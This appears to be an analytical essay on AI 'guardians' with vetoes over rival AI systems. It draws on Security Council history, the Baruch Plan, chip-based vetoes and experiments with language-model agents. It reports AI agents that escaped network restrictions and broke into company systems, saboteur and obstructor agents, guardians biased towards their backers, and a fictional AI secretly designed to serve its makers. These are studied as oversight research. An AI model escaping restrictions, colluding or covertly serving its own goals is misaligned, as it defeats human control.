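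The wording of the choices matters too. In one version of the 2016 experiment, the veto button said "red" and the button for an ordinary vote against blue said "abstain". Each choice had the same consequences as before, but the labels changed how people voted and how well their groups did. If a developer labels a guardian's veto as a plain "no", the guardian may therefore cast vetoes that it otherwise wouldn't.

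None of this works unless the members want the same thing. In the jar game, the others could infer from a veto that someone had strong evidence. Suppose an AI guardian vetoes 60 per cent of unjustified interventions and 2 per cent of justified ones. Its veto is then 30 times as likely when an intervention is unjustified, so the others should take it seriously. If the guardian instead vetoes every intervention against its backer, the others can't learn from those vetoes whether an intervention was justified.

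### Can AI agents reach agreement?

Researchers have begun running similar games with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. The agents exchanged proposals for up to 50 rounds. A run succeeded if two-thirds voted to stop and all the honest agents then held the same number, which had to be one of the agents' starting numbers.

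Even with no saboteurs, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. The agents were copies of two small models from 2025. The larger model succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs and the smaller in 15.8 per cent. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen. Telling agents built on the larger model that saboteurs might be present cut their success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent, although there were none. When there were saboteurs, the groups usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong number. A saboteur among AI guardians might only need to prevent agreement, if a dangerous system keeps running by default.

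AI agents can reach agreement. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents working as a team had to resolve conflicts, nearly all over who would take which goal. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed on more than 90 per cent of these conflicts in the first round. This was an easier problem than getting sixteen agents to settle on one number, because the agents had a common task and most of the conflicts involved only two of them.

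Conflicting instructions make agreement harder for some models than for others. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate projects with five issues to settle, such as budget and location. Each agent had its own private priorities, and one had secret instructions to prevent any deal. A deal needed four of the five votes, so the obstructor had no veto and could block a deal only if at least one honest agent also voted no. The table shows results before the agents could track whom they trusted. A deal counts as invalid if an agent accepted less than it would have got from no deal.

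| Model | Reasoning mode | Agreements | Invalid agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | On | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Off | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | On | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 99.5% | 67.8% |

A high agreement rate can therefore be a bad sign. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4 Mini almost always reached a deal, but often by accepting terms it should have refused. A guardian that behaved this way would rarely cause deadlock but would be a poor check on anyone.

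When Sarker and colleagues let the agents keep trust scores from one game to the next, the agents identified the obstructor within a few games. Keeping scores raised agreement by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the agents were also told explicitly how to use them. With a veto, the obstructor could have kept blocking every deal even after the others identified it.

### Vetoes in the hands of AI agents

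*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested a veto more directly. Three copies of a model each represented a group and were told to get it the highest payoff. One representative chose the final offer, and all three voted on it. In twelve games with conflicting interests, each played in two versions, GPT-4.1 agents passed 15 of 24 offers under majority rule, and all 15 made at least one group worse off. Under unanimity they passed two of 24, and both helped every group. When the groups' interests were aligned, the agents chose the best plan every time under both rules.

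The veto thus protected the minority, but under it the agents usually missed the one plan in each conflict game that would have helped all three groups. To find out why, Ali ran 60 new games under unanimity with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Before each offer, the representative with the most to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could publicly request a different one. The payoffs in one game were as follows.

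| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| No agreement | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer offered the plan that gave its own group 77 points. The requesting representative vetoed it, and everyone got the payoffs for no agreement. Someone reading the record of the vote would blame the representative that cast the veto, although it had asked for a deal that was better for all three. The proposer could have gained 16 points for its own group by offering the other compromise.

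This pattern was common. In all 60 games, the threatened representative requested a plan that would benefit everyone, but without a hint the proposer got such a plan passed in only six. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. The hint helped a lot, but mostly by stopping the proposer from overreaching. Two of the four plans in each game helped everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them about half the time.

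If AI guardians keep a log of vetoes, it should therefore also include the requests and alternatives that came before each vote. Otherwise a guardian could make a rival look obstructive by repeatedly proposing interventions that the rival was sure to reject, as some sponsors of Council resolutions do.

### Loyalty by instruction and bias from training

In Ali's 60 games with Qwen, played with and without the hint, representatives vetoed all 83 offers that would have reduced their own group's points and approved all 37 that helped everyone. This is good evidence that a model can use a veto to serve whoever it represents, but weak evidence that models do so without being told to. Ali had instructed each representative to serve its group, and had chosen this model partly because it rejected losing offers in a preliminary test. A backer could presumably get similar loyalty from a guardian with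 a sentence or two of instructions.

An inspector who can read a guardian's instructions could find that sentence, but a bias from training is harder to find because it is spread across the model's weights and may show only in its behaviour.

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested models from seven AI laboratories for bias of this kind. It compared each laboratory's base model, trained only to predict text, with the chat version the laboratory had further trained to answer people. Both versions had to choose sides in paired scenarios involving 28 pairs of countries, in English, French and Chinese. For six of the seven laboratories, the further training moved the model towards the developer's own country or region. The French company Mistral's model favoured France only when prompted in French.

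Six out of seven is suggestive, but the sample is small. If each model had been equally likely to move towards or away from its home country, at least six would have moved towards it about 6 per cent of the time. The training also changed the models' attitudes to other countries, so the developers may not have been aiming for a patriotic model. The language effect is also worrying, because inspectors who tested a guardian only in English could miss a bias that appears in its backer's language.

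Other evidence points the other way. *PowerBench* (2026) tested how models respond to requests that would shift power from one party to another, including some in which the user and the target came from opposite sides of the US-China rivalry. American and Chinese models treated the two sides differently, but both groups of models leaned in the same direction on every type of request. The researchers had expected each group to favour its own side.

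The two findings are compatible. Bladon and Bent measured how training changed a model, while *PowerBench* measured how finished models behaved. A Chinese model might lean strongly towards the United States at first because of the text it learned from, and still lean that way, though less, after its developer's training moved it towards China. The tasks also differed, since one involved picking a side in a scenario and the other involved refusing to help someone gain power. Refusals are probably the closer comparison for a guardian's vetoes, which is mildly reassuring.

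A model may also judge a proposal by who supports it. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) asked models to rate the same policies when endorsed by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia, and found that the endorser's identity clearly affected the ratings. Google's Gemini gave large penalties even to economic policies. Designers could reduce this effect by hiding which guardian proposed an intervention. The target would be harder to hide, because a guardian needs details of the suspect AI system to judge the danger, and those details may reveal that the guardian's own backer built the system.

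These studies concern countries, so they cannot settle whether a model would favor the firm that made it. A model with no patriotic bias might still resist the shutdown of its maker's products, or it might treat them like any other firm's.

UNBench, a benchmark published in 2025, uses Security Council records to test whether language models can predict if a draft resolution will pass, cast the vote a given country cast, and write a statement in that country's voice. A model that correctly predicts a Russian veto has shown knowledge of Russian policy, not a wish to help Russia. High accuracy on votes can also overstate a model's knowledge, because Council members vote yes most of the time.

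None of these experiments gave AI guardians with rival backers a veto over a protective intervention. The agents played roles in short games with nothing real at stake, and the human players played for small sums. Several of the AI models are much weaker than the best now available. Stronger models might find the compromises that GPT-4.1 and Qwen missed, but they might also bargain harder for whoever instructs them.

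To test whether AI guardians favour their own makers, researchers could give guardians built on different companies' models the same evidence about a dangerous AI system and vary only which company built it. If a guardian vetoed a shutdown more often when its own maker had built the system, without any instruction to protect it, training would be the likely cause. Adding such an instruction in half the runs would show how much an operator could increase this bias. The researchers would also have to make the shutdown look real, because a guardian that recognised the test might approve a shutdown that it would veto in a real case.

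## Proposals to give rival states or firms a check over AI

No AI guardian yet has a veto over a rival's systems. Governments argued over a similar arrangement for atomic energy within a year of founding the UN, and people who design AI treaties often refer to that attempt.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In January 1946 the General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the eleven Security Council members and Canada. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs. An American committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a public power administrator, proposed putting the technology under an international Atomic Development Authority. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the committee did not think inspections alone would be enough. The authority would therefore own the world's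 uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would also spread the plants among several countries, so that no single country would have them all if the scheme collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the Commission, kept most of this scheme but gave more of the mining and refining to private industry. He also added penalties. The committee had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch warned that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, leaving little time for debate. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. His proposed exception to the veto would apply only to atomic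 energy.

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the controls were working. An early step would be a worldwide survey of uranium and thorium, from which the Americans would learn what the Soviet Union had before giving up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the United States could then have abandoned the process with little loss. The Americans could therefore have stopped the plan, even though it would have removed the Soviet veto over punishing violations.

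Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first instead. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council would oversee compliance, with the veto still in force. The United States would have had to destroy its atomic weapons and then trust Soviet courts to punish Soviet violations.

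By December the two sides had moved closer on inspections. In mid-December the General Assembly unanimously endorsed an inspection system with no veto over its operations, and President Truman welcomed this in a report published by the Truman Library (1947). In *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948), the sociologist Edward Shils records that Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole but agreed that control bodies should decide by majority "in appropriate cases".

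They still disagreed about punishment. On 30 December the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report that included Baruch's ban on the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but it was held in the Commission, where no member had a veto. However, the Commission could only make recommendations to the Council, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a draft Council resolution approving the Commission's reports.

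### Why the plan failed

Shils blamed Soviet evasiveness, but also the American delegation's insistence on the veto clause. In the first weeks a compromise seemed possible, and French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to move the talks on to technical questions. The Americans responded with a memorandum that stated the limits on the veto even more explicitly. Time's *International* reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic" as soon as Baruch presented it.

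Some critics thought the clause was also unnecessary. Canada's delegate, General Andrew McNaughton, argued that sanctions against a great power would mean war whether that power cast a veto or simply resisted. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, similarly argued that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, without the Council's permission. This seems right about violations by a great power, but it is less convincing about a smaller state with a patron on the Council, because a veto could have protected it from mandatory sanctions.

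Dropping the clause would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to surrender it. A survey thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced more than enough obstacles to fail, which is more convincing than any account centred on the veto.

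*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports one lesson that researchers draw from this failure: rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The partial agreement of December 1946 suggests another, because the great powers accepted majority decisions about inspections much more readily than about punishment. The backers of AI guardians might similarly agree that nobody can veto an inspection, even if each insists on a veto over shutdowns.

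### Vetoes built into chips

Current proposals differ in what they would let a state or firm stop, and in whether it would need anyone else's agreement.

| Arrangement | What it could stop | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for AI chips | Much of a rival bloc's AI computing | Any one bloc |
| Joint approval of training runs | A new training run or large deployment | Any one of the approving blocs |
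| Treaty body with majority voting | Whatever the treaty forbids | A majority of members |
| Jointly built AI | Whatever its builders told it to prevent | The AI itself |
| Threatened sabotage | A rival's project, if the attack works | Any state able to attack |
| Outside assessors in late 2026 | Nothing directly | Only the developer |

The chip proposals depend on a device that engineers have not yet fully built. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would work.

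1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which monitors everything going in and out.
2. The second processor can certify facts about the chip's work, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the model.
3. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the chip.
4. The second processor needs regular updates, for example every three months. If it does not receive one, it stops the chip from operating.

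Whoever signs the updates or licences that AI chips depend on can control the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests two ways to turn this control into a mutual veto. The simpler one would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding licences. The other would let each bloc veto only new kinds of training run or much larger deployments. This would do less collateral damage but be harder to build, because the hardware would have to recognise which computations are subject to the veto.

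Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use such vetoes regularly. A country falling behind in AI may fear that its rival will soon be too far ahead to resist, and may consider attacking while it still can. A chip veto would give it a less violent threat, which it could use to bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology. The leading country would give up some freedom in return for a lower risk of attack.

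This is plausible, and it has an advantage over the Security Council's veto, because a deadlock would stop the disputed AI project rather than let it continue. But a state with a chip veto could demand trade concessions as easily as safety tests, much as Russia used the threat of a veto to shrink the aid programme in Syria.

Aarne and Petrie point out that if every approving state had to sign each update, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. In the worst case, a government that had secretly broken the controls on its own chips would refuse to sign, disabling only its rivals' chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some of the approving states extend the existing rules when the whole group cannot agree on new ones.

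It is hard to decide how many signatures an extension should need. If one is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two out of three are needed, two states could refuse together and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie also propose that chips report which rules they are running and still be able to do small computations after those rules expire. A majority requirement with these safeguards looks best, because no single state could then shut everything down.

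States could also adopt new rules by vote instead of requiring unanimity. If a change needs *k* of *n* votes, a state must hold *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) For example, if a change needs seven of ten votes, a state needs four to block it. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on enough votes to block changes, which would effectively give them a veto.

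A government might cheat by tampering with chips before they leave the factory. Inspectors could test a random sample to catch this. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Rival blocs could also each supply a processor for the same device, which would lock itself if the processors' outputs differed. Neither measure would deal with ordinary chips that a government had already stockpiled.

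The agreement would also have to be worth keeping. Suppose keeping it is worth 1 to each government, winning the AI race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or causing a catastrophe is worth nothing. Suppose also that a government that cheats first wins 75 per cent of the races that do not end in catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*) × 0.75 × 1.5, which is less than 1 only if *p* is above about 11 per cent. Aarne and Petrie reach a similar figure, 10 per cent, with their own model, which they consider grounds for optimism. But the result depends heavily on how much governments value winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold rises from about 11 to 33 per cent.

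### Majority votes, a shared AI and sabotage

A treaty body with majority voting could act against a member's AI project without that member's consent. The obvious objection, which the Soviet Union made in 1946, is that a great power will not join a body in which its rivals can outvote it. Aarne and Petrie give a modern example, in which a majority slows down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses. They reply that governments might accept the risk if none could tell who would be in the minority.

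Experience with chemical weapons gives some support to majority voting, at least for investigations. After Russia's vetoes ended the UN inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let its own staff identify the attackers. Russia voted against this but could not veto it. The investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, although the organisation could not punish anyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an annotated draft treaty, similarly cites precedents to show that governments can set up a mechanism, but warns that these precedents do not prove the mechanism will work.

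Rivals could also build one AI together to enforce their treaty. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a version of this. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments expect to keep the peace. But the two systems secretly design it to serve their own goals, and it eventually kills nearly everyone.

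The scenario is fiction, but it illustrates a real objection. If every state relies on the same system, no independent system remains to catch its mistakes. It would help if human engineers from both sides built and tested the joint AI instead of leaving the design to systems they did not trust, but each side would still need ways to inspect a system more capable than its inspectors. They would also have to decide who could correct it later. If correction needed everyone's consent, one state could keep a faulty enforcer running.

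Deterrence by sabotage requires no joint decisions. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would disrupt the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, going as far as bombing data centres. Each state would hold back from such a bid because it expected this response. Aarne and Petrie describe their chip veto as a less explosive version of the same idea.

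Sabotage depends on knowing what a rival is doing, and the early nuclear age suggests that states may not know. Zaidi and Dafoe write that American generals and commentators called for attacks on the Soviet bomb programme between 1945 and 1949. But the public was tired of war, and an attack would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of much of Europe. American officials also overestimated their lead. One war plan assumed that the American nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

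Supporters can answer that the largest AI data centres are easier to see from space than a uranium plant was in the 1940s, and that a cyberattack is much less dangerous than an invasion. But satellites cannot detect a better training method, and the victim of a cyberattack may not treat it as minor. Sabotage also lacks the protection against error that a veto gives, because a government can act without first persuading others. One government's false alarm could therefore start a war.

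### What exists in late 2026

The UN discusses AI but has no power to stop it. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Russia argued that work in the Council would duplicate efforts elsewhere, according to the Stimson Center. The General Assembly has scheduled a series of discussions on AI and created a 40-member scientific advisory panel.

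In September 2026 the panel examined a serious incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents being trained and tested had got round network restrictions and broken into parts of the company's systems and those of another firm, Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The panel, which could not order OpenAI to do anything, warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable systems.

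The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20, a group of large economies, works by consensus, so any member can hold up the text. Independent checks would be useful, but the announced terms do not give one country the power to stop another's AI system.

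President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with American companies, on 29 September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. All six companies are American, so the accord gives China no check over the companies that signed it, nor does it give those companies a check over Chinese developers.

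Outside assessors have already begun work at two of these companies. Anthropic (2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, said it had given six staff of the evaluation organisation METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI (2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

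These assessors can influence what firms do. METR (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that when the tests began, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a kind of training by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. But redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an assessment. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help others move faster. The reason is understandable, but readers had to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

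Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop a project. They propose an independent supervisor with the authority to do so. Companies would first accept that authority by contract, and governments would later put it into law. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose giving universities and other institutions a veto over military uses of their AI research, with narrow triggers and a right of appeal. Either proposal would provide a stronger check than a report, but would not bind developers in countries that had not adopted it.

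### Could firms act as independent checks?

Firms would be more useful as backers of AI guardians if they could resist their own governments and cooperate with one another. In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic requested a rehearing (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), but the ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk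 Designation Upheld*).

The dispute is evidence that a firm can refuse its government's terms and that the government can punish it for refusing. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, which is a particular problem for AI guardians. A government that takes this view is unlikely to tolerate a guardian that can veto its actions and that a private company can alter. It may demand control of the guardian, and guardians from several American firms could then act as a single guardian.

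There is better evidence that rival firms can cooperate. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, the two firms had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms, and both brought forward their own switch to newer standards to the first half of 2027.

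The two fierce competitors acted responsibly, but this was an easier case than a veto because both rely on secure communications and neither had to let the other block a product. They also told the American government before telling the public, which is sensible for a security flaw but would not reassure a foreign rival. A harder test would be whether one company would delay a profitable model because the other's guardian objected.

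International bodies may not give firms a vote. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) observes that organisations like the UN are poorly suited to companies taking part directly, and often oppose it. Aarne and Petrie think a few large multinationals might have enough leverage to negotiate votes for themselves. Otherwise, firms would have to act through the governments that regulate them.

### Waiting for a crisis

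In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI disaster. In their view, the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty, and China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to its models. Chip devices that certify a training run without revealing the model might ease China's objection, but they would not give the United States a reason to sign. Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to "weaken vetoes" by leaving less time for decisions and making the consequences of inaction too serious to accept.

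They cite the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, after which governments agreed new safety rules, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter regulation of banks. They acknowledge that the response to COVID-19 was disjointed. Chernobyl is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the treaty that governments adopted within five months required them to notify one another of nuclear accidents but gave nobody the power to close another country's reactor.

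The Security Council's record also gives reason to doubt that a crisis would break a deadlock. Permanent members used their vetoes despite mass killing in Syria, Ukraine and Gaza, because each was protecting itself or an ally. The destruction of two Japanese cities did not lead to international control of atomic weapons. A crisis seems most likely to weaken vetoes when it threatens all the veto-holders and none of them expects to gain from it. A loss of control over an AI system might meet those conditions, unlike an AI-assisted attack by one state on another.

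The OpenAI incident was a small test of the theory. In September 2026, soon after the incident became public, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent access. They did not give the evaluators or anyone else the power to stop the companies.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing for a larger crisis by drafting treaties in advance, agreeing which risks are unacceptable and building the technical means to shut models down. This is good advice even if a crisis does not end the deadlock, since nobody could design a shutdown system during an emergency. The treaties would also have to specify who decides that a crisis has begun. Governments disputed that kind of trigger when the United States, and later three European states, invoked the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran.

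## How far the comparison with AI guardians holds

Anyone designing a shutdown system before a crisis has to decide how much of the Security Council's experience applies. Five conditions explain most of the Council's failures: its veto-holders are rivals, one of them may itself be the threat, each can block a decision, each can act without the others, and the Council depends on governments to carry out its decisions. Nobody has yet built a guardian with a veto over a rival's systems, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from how states and firms behave now.

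| Condition | Guardians backed by states | Guardians backed by firms |
|---|---|---|
| Backers are rivals | Yes | Yes, but they share an interest in avoiding regulation |
| A backer may be the threat | Yes | Yes, though more often by accident |
| Each backer can block action | If a treaty or chip design allows it | Only while governments allow it |
| Backers can act alone | Yes | Mostly by refusing to supply or serve others |
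| Enforcement depends on others | Yes | Yes, but courts can help within one country |

### Where states and firms differ

States would probably bring their existing rivalries to the guardians they backed. A government that shields an ally at the UN has little reason to let its guardian expose that ally's AI project.

A firm can gain customers when a competitor's model goes offline, so its guardian might approve a halt too readily. But two firms could overlook each other's violations, much as no permanent member told Russia that it should abstain from the 2014 vote on Crimea. Outsiders would see no deadlock, because neither guardian would propose an intervention.

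Guardians with different backers may also run on the same few models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. If a smaller state built its guardian on one of these models, the model's developer might be able to influence two votes.

A backer can be the threat under either arrangement, but its intent matters. Russia chose to invade Ukraine, and a government that used AI to seize power would likewise want its guardian to stay silent. A developer that loses control of a system has not chosen to cause harm and may be the first victim. When OpenAI's agents broke into parts of its own systems in 2026, the company had every reason to stop them, but its engineers noticed the traffic without understanding it. Another firm's guardian might have helped. The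 Council's record is therefore a better guide to deliberate misuse than to accidents, although a firm might still play down an accident that threatened its main product.

A firm's power to block is less secure than a permanent member's, because a government can remove it by passing a law, whereas no amendment to the UN Charter can remove a permanent member's veto unless that member ratifies it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists bans, nationalisation and kill switches among a state's checks on AI, but notes that firms can push back through lobbying and through governments' dependence on private cloud services. The paper covers only liberal democracies with market economies, and a Chinese firm would probably have less room to refuse its government.

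A technical veto can be harder to bypass than a legal one. NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's authorisation, but a chip that needs five signatures will not run with four unless someone breaks its security. Aarne and Petrie add that if every participant must sign new rules, the one most willing to take risks sets the level of caution for all. Adding participants tends to make this worse.

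Giving every guardian a veto would at least remove the inequality that smaller states objected to in 1945. Abe (2026) notes in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* that a permanent member has about 100, 10 or 2.5 times the voting power of an elected member, depending on which of three standard indices is used. Five guardians with one veto each would have equal power on all three indices, but their decisions would be easier to block than under majority voting, so equal power does not prevent paralysis.

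States can bypass a shared procedure even when no veto blocks it. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) repeats the arms control expert Paul Walker's question of why the Americans, if they knew enough about the sites to bomb them, had not requested a challenge inspection. Any member of the convention can demand such an inspection, at short notice, in another member state. The Americans may have doubted that Syria would cooperate, or wanted to punish it. A state able to disable a rival's data centre might similarly bypass a shared procedure that worked.

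Firms have fewer ways to do this, because breaking into a competitor's computers is a crime. But a cloud company can suspend a customer, and a chip maker can stop deliveries, without anyone's vote. The Council has never had a court that could enforce an agreement against a permanent member. Firms in one country could sign a contract that its courts would enforce, but an American court could do little about a data centre in China.

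### Five guardians and two voting rules

Suppose five guardians with different backers judge every proposal independently, and each wrongly rejects a justified intervention 10 per cent of the time. If all five must agree, the intervention goes ahead 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). If three votes are enough, it goes ahead 99 per cent of the time, which is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five approvals (10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵).

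Suppose each guardian also wrongly approves 10 per cent of unjustified interventions. Unanimity then lets through 1 in 100,000 of them (0.1⁵), while a three-of-five rule lets through about 0.9 per cent. Unanimity therefore blocks about 40 more of every hundred justified interventions than the three-of-five rule does, but less than one more of every hundred unjustified ones. It is the better rule only if the total harm from carrying out every unjustified proposal would be more than about 47 times the total benefit from carrying out every justified one.

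If one guardian always protects its backer, the group can never act against that backer under a unanimity rule. Under the three-of-five rule, it can act if three of the other four guardians approve, which they do about 95 per cent of the time.

The three-of-five rule is less effective against alliances. If a second guardian protects the suspect backer, the other three must all approve, and the chance of action falls to 73 per cent (0.9³). If a third joins them, the chance falls to zero. Majority voting therefore works only if no bloc controls three of the five guardians, and three American firms under pressure from one government could form such a bloc.

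### When guardians make the same mistakes

These figures assume that guardians make mistakes independently of one another, which is unlikely to be true of current AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

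Kohli converts this correlation into a number of independent votes with the formula *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation. Nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and groups of five to about two. Adding more models cannot raise the total above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors. More accurate guardians may therefore make fewer mistakes but be worse at catching each other's.

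To see the effect on voting, suppose that in 39 per cent of cases something the five guardians share, such as a gap in their training, makes them all give the same answer, right or wrong. In the other cases they judge independently. Each guardian still errs 10 per cent of the time, and the correlation between any two is 0.39.

| Outcome | Unanimity, independent errors | Unanimity, shared errors | Three of five, independent errors | Three of five, shared errors |
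|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified intervention goes ahead | 59% | 71% | 99% | 96% |
| Unjustified intervention goes ahead | 0.001% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Justified intervention goes ahead when one guardian always protects its backer | 0% | 0% | 95% | 93% |

Shared errors make deadlock less likely under a unanimity rule, because the guardians agree more often. But they also remove nearly all of the rule's main advantage, its protection against unjustified interventions. The chance of approving one rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 26, almost as high as under the three-of-five rule.

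The exact figure depends on how the errors are shared. If cases instead varied gradually in difficulty (a beta-binomial model), the same correlation of 0.39 would give a 1.4 per cent chance that all five wrongly approve. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the average correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all of them fail together. In its test of 67 models from 21 providers, all of them missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, compared with about 2.3 per cent predicted from the correlations between pairs. Designers would have to measure joint failures directly, which would require a large set of test cases because such failures are rare.

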